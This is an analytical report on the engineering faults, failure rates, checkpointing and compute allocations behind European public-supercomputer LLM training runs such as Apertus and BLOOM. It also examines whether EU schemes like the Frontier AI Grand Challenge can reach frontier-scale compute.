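On Alps, exchanges between chips slowed down as the engineers added nodes. Working with the machine's suppliers, they traced the delay to libfabric, a software library that passes messages to the network. The network sorts traffic into classes so that short control messages don't queue behind bulk data. Libfabric was sending one kind of control message, a request to fetch data from another node, in the default class. When the network was busy, these requests waited, which delayed the transfers that depended on them. The engineers moved the requests to the right class, and libfabric has included the fix since version 2.2.

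Mismatched versions of libfabric and the plug-in that links it to Nvidia's communication software also caused slowdowns. Communication was unstable and restarts took longer until the engineers settled on one tested combination of versions.

Each exchange also has a small fixed delay, however little data it carries. The training software was making many small exchanges, so the team set it to bundle them into fewer, larger ones.

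### Crashes and missing memory

Nodes also crashed frequently during long jobs because of a fault in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The fault was a race condition, which appears only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order, and calls from Nvidia's driver could trigger it. A developer had reported and fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel that the centre had validated for Alps still contained it. The engineers put a corrected version of the faulty function inside Nvidia's driver, which they could install quickly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead describe the repair as a patch to the running kernel, and say it made the system much more stable.

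Another fault used up GPU memory. The GH200 chip combines its CPU and GPU memory into one system. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory and should release the space when a program needs it. On Alps, some of these copies ended up in GPU memory, and a defect often kept them there. Training jobs then ran out of memory, on different nodes each time. The engineers cleared the copies before each job and used a node only if at least 90% of its GPU memory was available. Until Nvidia fixed its driver, copies could still build up during long jobs.

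The driver also moved frequently used data into GPU memory automatically. This flooded some processor cores with interrupts and made training speed unpredictable, so the engineers switched the feature off until a corrected version came out.

### Storage shared with other users

The tokenised training text for Apertus filled about 63 terabytes. At first the team kept it on a file system shared with other users of Alps, and training speed varied between runs with identical settings. After the engineers dealt with network and driver faults, most of the remaining variation came from other users' jobs.

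Training uses storage in two different ways. The chips constantly read small pieces of text, which requires quick responses, while saving a copy of the model produces a long stream of data. The engineers moved the text to flash storage and sent the saved copies to hard disks. Training speed became much steadier, but problems returned when the team trained the 8B model, which processes text faster and so reads more of it each second.

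Tokenising the whole Apertus dataset took only about 60 node-hours, but it temporarily made the file system less available to other users of Alps. Alps is not the only machine with such problems. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lists unreliable file systems, failed nodes and "noisy neighbors" among the conditions that data preparation must be able to handle.

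### Jobs that failed at launch

GPU programs compile some of their code when a job starts. The compiler in one release of Nvidia's standard software bundle occasionally crashed during this step. The fault was hard to reproduce in small tests, but it prevented almost every large job from starting.

A rare fault becomes a near-certainty at scale because a single failure stops the whole job. If each of n processes fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is:

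1 − (1 − p)^n

If each process independently has a 0.1% chance of failing at launch, a job with 32 processes fails to launch about 3% of the time, and one with 4,096 processes fails 98% of the time.

The Apertus team could not simply install a newer bundle, because its code depended on the old bundle's version of PyTorch, an AI software library. Instead, the engineers built a custom container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs, with a newer compiler. The team later moved to a corrected bundle.

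### Speed after the repairs

Before the repairs, training speed on 2,048 chips swung sharply and runs restarted often. Afterwards, speed stayed nearly constant apart from short, regular dips when the software cleared unused memory or saved a copy of the model. Occasional irregular dips remained, which the engineers attributed to the shared file system.

They also sped up the chips without using more power. AI training usually depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so they used an Nvidia setting that shifts part of the power budget from memory to the processing cores.

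On 4,096 chips, the Apertus 70B run processed about 3 million tokens per second. The team tested how well the run scaled by increasing the number of chips from 32 to 4,096 while keeping the amount of text per step fixed. Using 128 times as many chips made training about 102 times as fast, an efficiency of about 80%. The chips spent the other 20% or so of their time on communication and other overhead.

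### Checkpoints and chained jobs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a run needs to continue, including the parameters. After a crash, the team restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time. The Young-Daly formula estimates the checkpoint interval that minimizes the total time lost.

Suppose that a checkpoint delays training by C seconds and that failures occur every M seconds on average. Saving every W seconds takes up C/W of the running time. Each failure destroys W/2 seconds of work on average, which takes up another W/2M. The sum is smallest when:

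W = √(2 × C × M)

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* lists a third cost, the time needed to replace hardware and restart the job. This cost doesn't depend on checkpoint spacing, so it drops out of the formula.

The Apertus team used the formula to settle on a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at 5.7 seconds a step. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that a checkpoint takes a few seconds and that failures come a few hours apart. For a 10-second checkpoint and a failure every four hours, the formula gives an interval of nine minutes. An interval of 24 minutes would suit a machine that fails about once a day. The longer interval wastes little extra time, because at one failure every four hours it loses 5.6% of the running time, compared with 3.7% for the nine-minute interval.

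Alps, like most shared machines, limits how long a job can run. Even after the centre raised the limit to 48 hours, a three-month run needed at least 45 jobs in sequence. Each job queued the next one once it had started properly, and a scheduler rule prevented two copies from running at once. A few minutes before the limit, the scheduler sent a warning so that the job could save a checkpoint and stop. The centre also created a separate queue for large jobs and gave it spare nodes.

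How many spares a run needs depends on how often a restart on the same hardware is enough. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites data showing that it was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but for 73% in a separate study on 256 GPUs.

Jean Zay's scheduler tied each job to a single user, so if that person was away, nobody else on BLOOM's team could stop a faulty run. According to Hugging Face, the engineers wrote a workaround that let colleagues do so. The team covered nights without formal shifts because it had members in Europe and on Canada's west coast.

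### Faster arithmetic that failed

Late in the Apertus 70B run, the team tried to speed up training by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic. Throughput rose by about 26%, which would have saved a fifth of the chip time over a whole run. But after about 300 billion tokens the prediction error jumped, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished with 16-bit numbers.

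Eight bits can represent far fewer values than 16, so unusually large values inside the model are harder to handle. The developers had studied design changes that would reduce such values, but when pretraining began they didn't consider the changes proven enough to include.

BigScience had run into a similar problem before BLOOM. Its failed 104-billion-parameter trial model used FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above about 65,000, so larger results overflow and can derail training. For BLOOM, the team switched to BF16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range with less precision. Olatunji Ruwase, an engineer from outside Hugging Face, wrote the necessary software in January 2022, two months before the main run.

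Hugging Face described the weeks before that run as the hardest part of the project. The engineers got access to the A100 chips only at the last moment, and some faults, including two that made the program hang, appeared only when the program ran on all 48 nodes.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was harder to run on Alps than pretraining because several programs have to run at the same time and exchange data. Many copies of the model generate text, other software scores it, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the parameters.

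The software for this had worked in research experiments, but few people had used it on large scientific machines. Components required particular versions of one another, and some fixes were available only in unreleased code. Building a new container could take 8 to 10 hours, so testing one change could take most of a day. The engineers eventually automated the building and testing.

Like the compiler crash, another fault became more likely as the job used more nodes. Each copy of the model receives messages through a numbered port on its node, and the software chose the numbers at random. If two copies on a node got the same number, the job failed. Coles and colleagues put the chance of a collision at about 0.6% at small scale and roughly 78% on 256 nodes. If 0.6% is the chance for a single node, the formula gives almost the same result, 1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 79%. The engineers found the fault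 in the source code and corrected it.

Starting a job also overwhelmed the file system with thousands of simultaneous reads, because by default every GPU separately loaded Apertus 70B, which takes up about 150 gigabytes. The engineers changed the software so that one process read the model and sent it to the others over the network. After they also tuned memory use, jobs could run for 18 to 24 hours without interruption.

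These difficulties may help explain why the first Apertus release had no reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, though this is a guess.

### Moving Nvidia code to AMD chips

The Apertus engineers could use Nvidia's software because Alps has Nvidia chips. Teams on LUMI, which has AMD chips, had extra work to do. Much of the speed of AI training depends on kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. Hugging Face explains that BLOOM needed several custom kernels to train quickly. These kernels were written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so they run only on Nvidia chips. A team that moves such code to LUMI has to replace each kernel with an AMD version or accept slower training.

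Changes to a model's design can require new kernels too. Apertus uses an unusual activation function, and the standard code for it failed to compile. The centre's engineers wrote a CUDA kernel for it, then made it about 20% faster. On LUMI, they would have had to do this work for AMD's chips.

Poro's reported speed gives a rough idea of the performance teams could get from LUMI. It comes to 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 512 AMD modules, or roughly 18% of their peak of about 3.8 × 10^14 each in 16-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia chips, BLOOM reached 32% of peak and Apertus 29%. At 30%, Poro would have needed about 40 days instead of 66. Software was probably only part of the reason for the gap, since chips from different makers don't come equally close to their advertised peaks.

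The penalty was in speed, not in the quality of the model, as the twin OLMo 7B runs showed.

### Failures on public and private machines

BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs, and one or two failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost an hour and a half of work on average. In total, these losses came to 1–2% of the running time. The run continued on spare nodes while Jean Zay's staff replaced the broken GPUs. Several longer stoppages of 5 to 10 hours had other causes, including a PyTorch fault and a full disk.

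Meta's record for Llama 3 405B, published in 2024, covers a much larger run on 16,384 H100s. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to The AI Engineer's *Why Your Multi-GPU Training Job Keeps Dying*, or one about every three hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives some of the causes:

- Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions.
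- Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72.
- Network switches and cables caused 35.
- Ordinary processors caused only two.

The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions. It also describes Acme, a cluster where training on more than 1,000 A100s failed every one to two days.

A larger machine fails more often because it has more parts, so the table gives chip-hours per failure for each run. The last row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), and its rate assumes eight GPUs per server.

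| Run | Chips | Reported failures | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM on Jean Zay | 384 | 1–2 a week, GPUs only | 32,000–65,000 |
| Acme | over 1,000 | one every 1–2 days | at least 24,000–48,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later run on a private cluster | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 |

Jean Zay's chips therefore failed about as often as Meta's. The comparison slightly favours Jean Zay, because its figure leaves out failures that didn't involve a GPU. Alps may have been less reliable. At Meta's rate, a run on 2,048 to 4,096 chips would have a failure every 12 to 25 hours, while the Apertus team expected one every few hours. The software faults on Alps could explain the difference. A storm also once caused a stoppage by interrupting the centre's lake-water cooling system.

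Commercial machines had some of the same troubles. Almazrouei and colleagues report that Falcon-180B's engineers traced most hardware failures on Amazon's cloud to corrupted GPU memory. Often the only sign was an invalid number in the results. K2-65B, the Emirati university's model, used 480 GPUs and had hardware problems almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Its team kept four spare nodes, as BLOOM's did.

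Meta had trouble keeping OPT-175B's training running a few months before BLOOM's run. It used about 1,000 A100s in Microsoft's cloud, and Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the job was running only 52–59% of the time. By Lockwood's figures, the chips averaged 25–29% of peak performance including downtime, slightly less than BLOOM's 32% on a public machine.

Private developers have since become much better at limiting lost time. The run on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training Apertus 70B would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once the software worked, including overheads. The arithmetic alone takes 59 days at the speed they measured, so they allowed for losing about a third of the time.

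A team that loses a third of its running time does only two-thirds of the computation its allocation allows. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, that loss puts the team about three months further behind. Apertus 70B was 2.7 years behind the frontier in training compute, so lost running time explains only a small part of the gap.

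## Allocations, staff and money

Apertus 70B had a compute ratio of about 80, mainly because the team received a small share of Alps and because Alps is itself small compared with the private machines used for the largest training runs.

Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, which can supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year. The 70B run used just over 6 million, about a sixteenth. The table shows how much training compute the team could have used with more time on the machine, at the efficiency it reached, and compares each case with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

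| Case | GPU-hours (millions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual 70B run | 6 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 80 |
| The same run with no faults and faster chips | 6 | up to 1.3 × 10^25 | 38 |
| All of Alps for three months | 24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 |
| All of Alps for six months | 47 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 10 |
| All of Alps for a year | 94 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 5 |

The second row makes generous assumptions about how much better engineering could have helped. It assumes that the team lost a third of its running time to faults and that the chips could have run at 40% of peak instead of 29%. Fixing both would have roughly doubled the compute, which equals about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The team's small share of Alps accounts for about 20 months of the 2.7-year delay, and the size of Alps accounts for the other 12.

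To meet the near-frontier mark for compute, the Swiss team would have needed exclusive use of every GH200 chip in the machine for a little over six months. A full year would have brought the ratio down to 5, but the largest runs would have kept growing while the team trained.

### How public machines share out their time

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre could at least adjust the Apertus team's share of Alps during the run. Coles and colleagues explain that its engineers can move nodes between groups of users by manually changing labels in the management software. The engineers lent the team extra nodes so that it could meet its release deadline. At other times, higher-priority work occupied most of Alps, and the engineers could guarantee the run only a minimum of progress. Some of that work was for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award.

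Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, first for the 70B model and then for the 8B model, and the release followed in early September. That left only about a month for post-training, testing and publishing the 8B model. The 70B model had longer, but the same people were working on both.

Teams must apply for time on the EU's machines through EuroHPC's calls for proposals, which differ in how much they offer and how long a decision takes. The table combines the 2026 timetable in IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* with the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

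| Type of access | Length of grant | Longest wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Lane, up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days |
| AI for Science and Collaborative Projects | 6 months | 1 month |
| Regular | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | 12 months | 6 months |

The quick grants are too small for training a large model. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 50,000 GPU-hours yield about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Companies that need more can apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to 12 months and is free for start-ups and smaller firms, according to Bayern Innovativ, the Bavarian innovation agency.

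Extreme Scale access offers the largest allocations, on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, but it has only two deadlines a year. A team that just misses the October deadline waits about six months for the next one and then up to six more for a decision, while the largest training runs grow about fivefold in a year. Language-model projects also compete with proposals from all fields of science, industry and the public sector, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call*.

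The delay comes mostly from peer review. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) requires a technical review and an expert review of each AI for Science proposal, which judge its excellence, likely impact and quality of planning. For Regular access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals. Peer review is a reasonable way to divide a scarce public resource among physicists, biologists and AI researchers, but it suits simulations with settled methods better than language models, because the best training recipe can change between the application and the run, as it did for BLOOM.

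EuroHPC also limits the share of its machines that each type of access can use, across all projects of that type. Under the 2024 rules, the type meant for AI and data-heavy work could use at most 20% of the time on machines with AI chips, while Extreme Scale could use up to 50% of the largest machines (Bas and Acelas, *Compute for Good*, 2024). Of the 120 AI-related applications EuroHPC received between 2021 and September 2023, only 17 were for Extreme Scale, which gives the largest grants, and three of those projects were already running.

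### One attempt per grant

A fixed grant leaves little room for a failed run. BLOOM's main run used 93% of the 1.16 million GPU-hours BigScience had budgeted, so the team couldn't have repeated it within that budget. The Apertus team didn't test its suspicions about the 70B model's learning rate until a year after the run.

Private developers spend heavily on finding such problems before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Hugging Face valued the BLOOM grant at €3 million, which works out to about €2.60 per GPU-hour. At that price, a full year of computing on all of Alps would be worth about €250 million, or roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI spent. The comparison is crude because BLOOM's chips were older and prices have changed, but no plausible price would close the gap.

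The budget gap is just as large for Europe as a whole. Bas and Acelas put EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 at about €7 billion, which covers every field of science and the machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research computing in 2025 alone.

OpenEuroLLM has had difficulty securing enough computing time, even though its 20 members include several of the centres that run EuroHPC's machines, as well as research institutions and companies. By March 2026, a year after the project started, it had secured what it called a substantial amount of time on four EuroHPC machines until the end of the project, but it expected to need more. Its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said that month that "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models, still remain".

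The project had earlier said its allocation was over 10 million GPU-hours. Even if every chip were as fast as those in Alps, the allocation would provide only about 10^25 FLOP at Apertus's efficiency, a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Many of the chips are slower, and the project has several models to train. It planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model first and a larger one later.

OpenEuroLLM also spent part of its first year building software that runs on several different machines, so that it would not depend on any one of them. A company with its own cluster doesn't have to do this.

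### Staff

Coles and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose academic machine can train a model like Apertus, but only with "substantial, sustained engineering effort". Their author list, which gives some idea of how many people that takes, includes a dozen specialists from the supercomputing centre and four from Nvidia, which supplied the chips, and HPE, which built the machine. The researchers who designed the model and prepared its training text worked separately, at EPFL, ETH Zurich and other institutions.

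Public grants mostly pay for computing time. Each winner of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge received €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours, which were worth about €5 million at the BLOOM price. If an engineer costs €100,000 a year, the cash would pay for two and a half engineers during the 12 months that winners had to train their models. A winner therefore needed other money for almost all of its staff, and an established company can find that money more easily than a university group or a new start-up.

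BigScience, which relied on volunteers and Hugging Face employees, did not pretrain a larger successor to BLOOM, perhaps as much for lack of computing time as for lack of people.

Some teams have stayed together and carried their skills into later projects. Several of the people behind Apertus went on to build version 1.5. The Finnish company Silo AI led the work on Poro. It is now part of AMD and co-leads OpenEuroLLM, which plans new Poro models.

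The Swiss centre is also trying to build its engineers' knowledge into tools for later teams. One gives a program a simple score for how fully it uses the chips, so that less experienced teams can catch a bad configuration before launching a large job. Another tests the nodes just before a job starts and cancels the job if any node behaves oddly. Several research groups on Alps had duplicated effort by each writing their own version of this test.

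None of these projects appears to have published figures on pay or on how many people left when a grant ended. The available evidence is about researchers in general. *Built for Purpose* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) cites a tracker that puts 57% of the world's top AI researchers in the United States and 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined. According to the paper, Europe also keeps losing graduates, particularly to the US. But the tracker samples authors at a leading AI conference, so it is weak evidence about the engineers who keep a training run going. It also can't show whether people left for better pay, more chips or more interesting colleagues.

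Post-training is probably the stage that suffers most from a shortage of staff. For a model like Apertus, it needs less computing time than pretraining but far more human judgement about what counts as a good answer. Volunteers labelled a sample of Apertus's example conversations on a website hosted by the supercomputing centre. The researchers used those labels to choose an automatic classifier, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which then sorted the whole collection. This used a few people's time efficiently, but the lag in the released model suggests that it did not make up for the lack of a larger team with more months to work. Technical problems may also have contributed to the lag.

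### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU's largest attempt to deal with these limits is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that the Commission and EuroHPC launched on 13 February 2026. It offers one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the winner is to train a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks".

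Applicants to the Frontier AI grand challenge had to be established and controlled in the EU, and to have experience building models of more than 100 billion parameters and handling all the official EU languages, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). These conditions ruled out most of the developers described in the previous sections, several of which had never trained a model above 34 billion parameters.

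The European Commission announced on 19 June that the winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its model is to be open and cover all 24 official EU languages. *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (Petryszyn, 2026), on the Polish site gram.pl, names Germany's Fraunhofer, which led the Teuken project, as a partner, but the Commission's announcement names only Domyn.

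Domyn, formerly iGenius, makes AI for banks, governments and heavy industry. It has built a model with about 260 billion parameters, and heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* also lists an earlier one with 355 billion.

#### How much computing the award provides

The size of the award depends on EuroHPC's total capacity. Most of that capacity sits in four machines:

| Machine | Chips | Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (operations per second) |
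|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 GH200 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| LUMI | 11,912 MI250X | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 H100 | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| Leonardo | A100s | up to 4.5 × 10^18 |
| Total | | 3.8 × 10^19 |

The JUPITER count comes from Bas and Acelas, who took it from preliminary data while the machine was still under construction. The Leonardo figure is an estimate based on the assumption that Leonardo is no faster than LUMI for AI, since it is slower on the standard supercomputer test.

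A share of 2.5% is then equal to about 940 H100s running all year, or 8.2 million GPU-hours. The whole of JUPITER could supply that in two weeks. At 30–40% utilisation, the award yields:

0.025 × (3.8 × 10^19) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × 0.3 to 0.4 ≈ 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The award provides one and a half to two times the compute used to train Apertus 70B and about half of that used for GPT-4. Grok 4 used 42 to 56 times as much as the award provides, so the award falls short of the near-frontier threshold for compute by a factor of at least four.

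The estimate leaves out EuroHPC's smaller machines and any that open during the grant. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, puts all of Europe's operating AI capacity at about 123,000 H100s at the beginning of 2026, which gives a generous upper limit. If EuroHPC owned all of this capacity, 2.5% of it for a year would yield 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and Grok 4's compute would still be 13 times that.

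The gap will be wider by the time EUROPA releases its model. If EUROPA trains for a year and releases the model in the second half of 2027, that will be two years after Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would by then use 25 times as much compute as Grok 4's and about 1,000 times as much as EUROPA's.

#### What 400 billion parameters would need

The award is more useful if EUROPA uses a mixture-of-experts design, as the call encourages. With a dense model of 400 billion parameters, the award would cover only 4 to 5 trillion tokens of training, about a third of the number used to train Apertus. A model with DeepSeek's share of active parameters would need only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the award provides four to six times that amount.

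Unlike most public teams so far, EUROPA therefore has enough computing time to run experiments, make a second attempt if the first run fails and do a large amount of post-training. DeepSeek's pretraining used about a third as much compute as this award provides, and its R1-0528 model trailed OpenAI's o1 by only five months. A lag under 12 months is possible with this much compute, but only for a team whose methods are about as good as DeepSeek's were. The award includes support from EuroHPC's AI specialists, but not a proven training recipe.

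It is also uncertain whether EUROPA's model will count as publicly trained. Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* reports that Domyn is developing its own supercomputer, Colosseum, which the company describes as Europe's largest dedicated to AI. If most of the pretraining moves there, the model will be evidence of what a publicly subsidized company can do rather than what public supercomputers can do.

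### Pooling sites

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele propose that Europe make better use of the chips it already has. Until recently, training the largest models required thousands of chips at one site. Distributed training techniques let data centres in different places work on one model. Links between sites are slower than links inside a building, so the sites must exchange less data or do so less often.

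They argue that this would ease two of Europe's difficulties, electricity and politics. Power companies are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one very large one, and each site can join its own country's queue for a grid connection. Countries would also find it easier to agree, because more of them would host part of the infrastructure.

They acknowledge that distributed training adds no chips. They count about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, against Europe's 123,000. By 2030 they expect 3.2 million in Europe, including planned sites, and at least 19.4 million in the United States, which would shrink the gap from about elevenfold to sixfold.

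Pooling chips could still allow a larger single run. All of Europe's chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, most of the total used to train Grok 4. But many of those chips belong to companies with their own customers. A tenth of the chips would perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the generous estimate for the Grand Challenge.

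The RAND study is based on published research, expert interviews and calculations, and did not include a test run across European machines. On public supercomputers, engineers would also have to make one program run well on two kinds of chip, because LUMI has AMD chips and the other large EuroHPC machines have Nvidia's. They would need to agree on a time when several centres could all suspend their other users' work.

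### Building gigafactories

The planned AI gigafactories would add chips, but a developer's compute would depend more on how a machine is shared than on its size. A single developer using 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation could perform 3.2 × 10^26 operations, a compute ratio of 1.6 against Grok 4. With 2.5% of one gigafactory for a year, the same developer could perform 3.2 × 10^25 operations, a ratio of 16.

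Hess and Sieker doubt that Europe has developers who could fill such a site. They count 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025. Five companies, none of them European, trained 25 of these, and Mistral, the only European developer on the list, trained two. They think a gigafactory is more likely to serve many smaller customers and that the Commission should plan for this from the start. In that case, as on a public supercomputer, no single project could get most of the chips.

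Others want public access to be spread widely. EAIF (2026) asked in a letter on the gigafactories for priority for European start-ups, smaller firms and research institutions, and warned that governments would struggle to commit large sums within the call's deadlines. EuroHPC opened a call for gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and will buy computing time from the chosen sites jointly with several member countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). How they divide that time will determine whether anyone can use it for a frontier-sized run.

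### Leaving the frontier to others

Bas and Acelas, writing for a Spanish-language organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, argued in 2024 that EuroHPC's machines should not be used to pursue frontier models. They gave three reasons. Private clusters were already far larger, and JUPITER, then unfinished, would have a quarter of the capacity xAI's cluster already had. EuroHPC's rules prevented any company from getting a decisive share. Europe's strongest AI companies could get chips elsewhere, as Mistral did from Microsoft.

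The gap in size has since widened, because xAI had doubled its cluster by March 2025. The Grand Challenge partly overcomes the problem with the rules by giving one project far more than an ordinary grant, but the calculation above shows that the share is still too small. The last argument has held up less well. Domyn entered the competition while building its own supercomputer, so free hours on public machines evidently still attract a company with other options.

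They wanted EuroHPC to support work that leading companies neglect, such as AI for health care and climate adaptation, and to lower the minimum project size so that more safety researchers could apply. They also proposed reserving computing time for the EU's AI Office to test frontier models built by others. These uses all need far less computing time than a frontier training run, and they already suit a machine shared by many small projects.

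SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is offering €125 million over 24 months to teams with new designs or ways of training through its Next Frontier AI Challenge, which excludes incremental improvements to existing ones (SPRIND (2026)). The agency hopes to create three European laboratories, with up to €1 billion in further funding, and tells applicants not to try to catch up with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. Unlike a grant of GPU-hours, this money can also pay salaries. Even if all of it went on computing, it would buy only a few runs of 10^25 FLOP, so the plan depends on somebody finding a method that needs much less.
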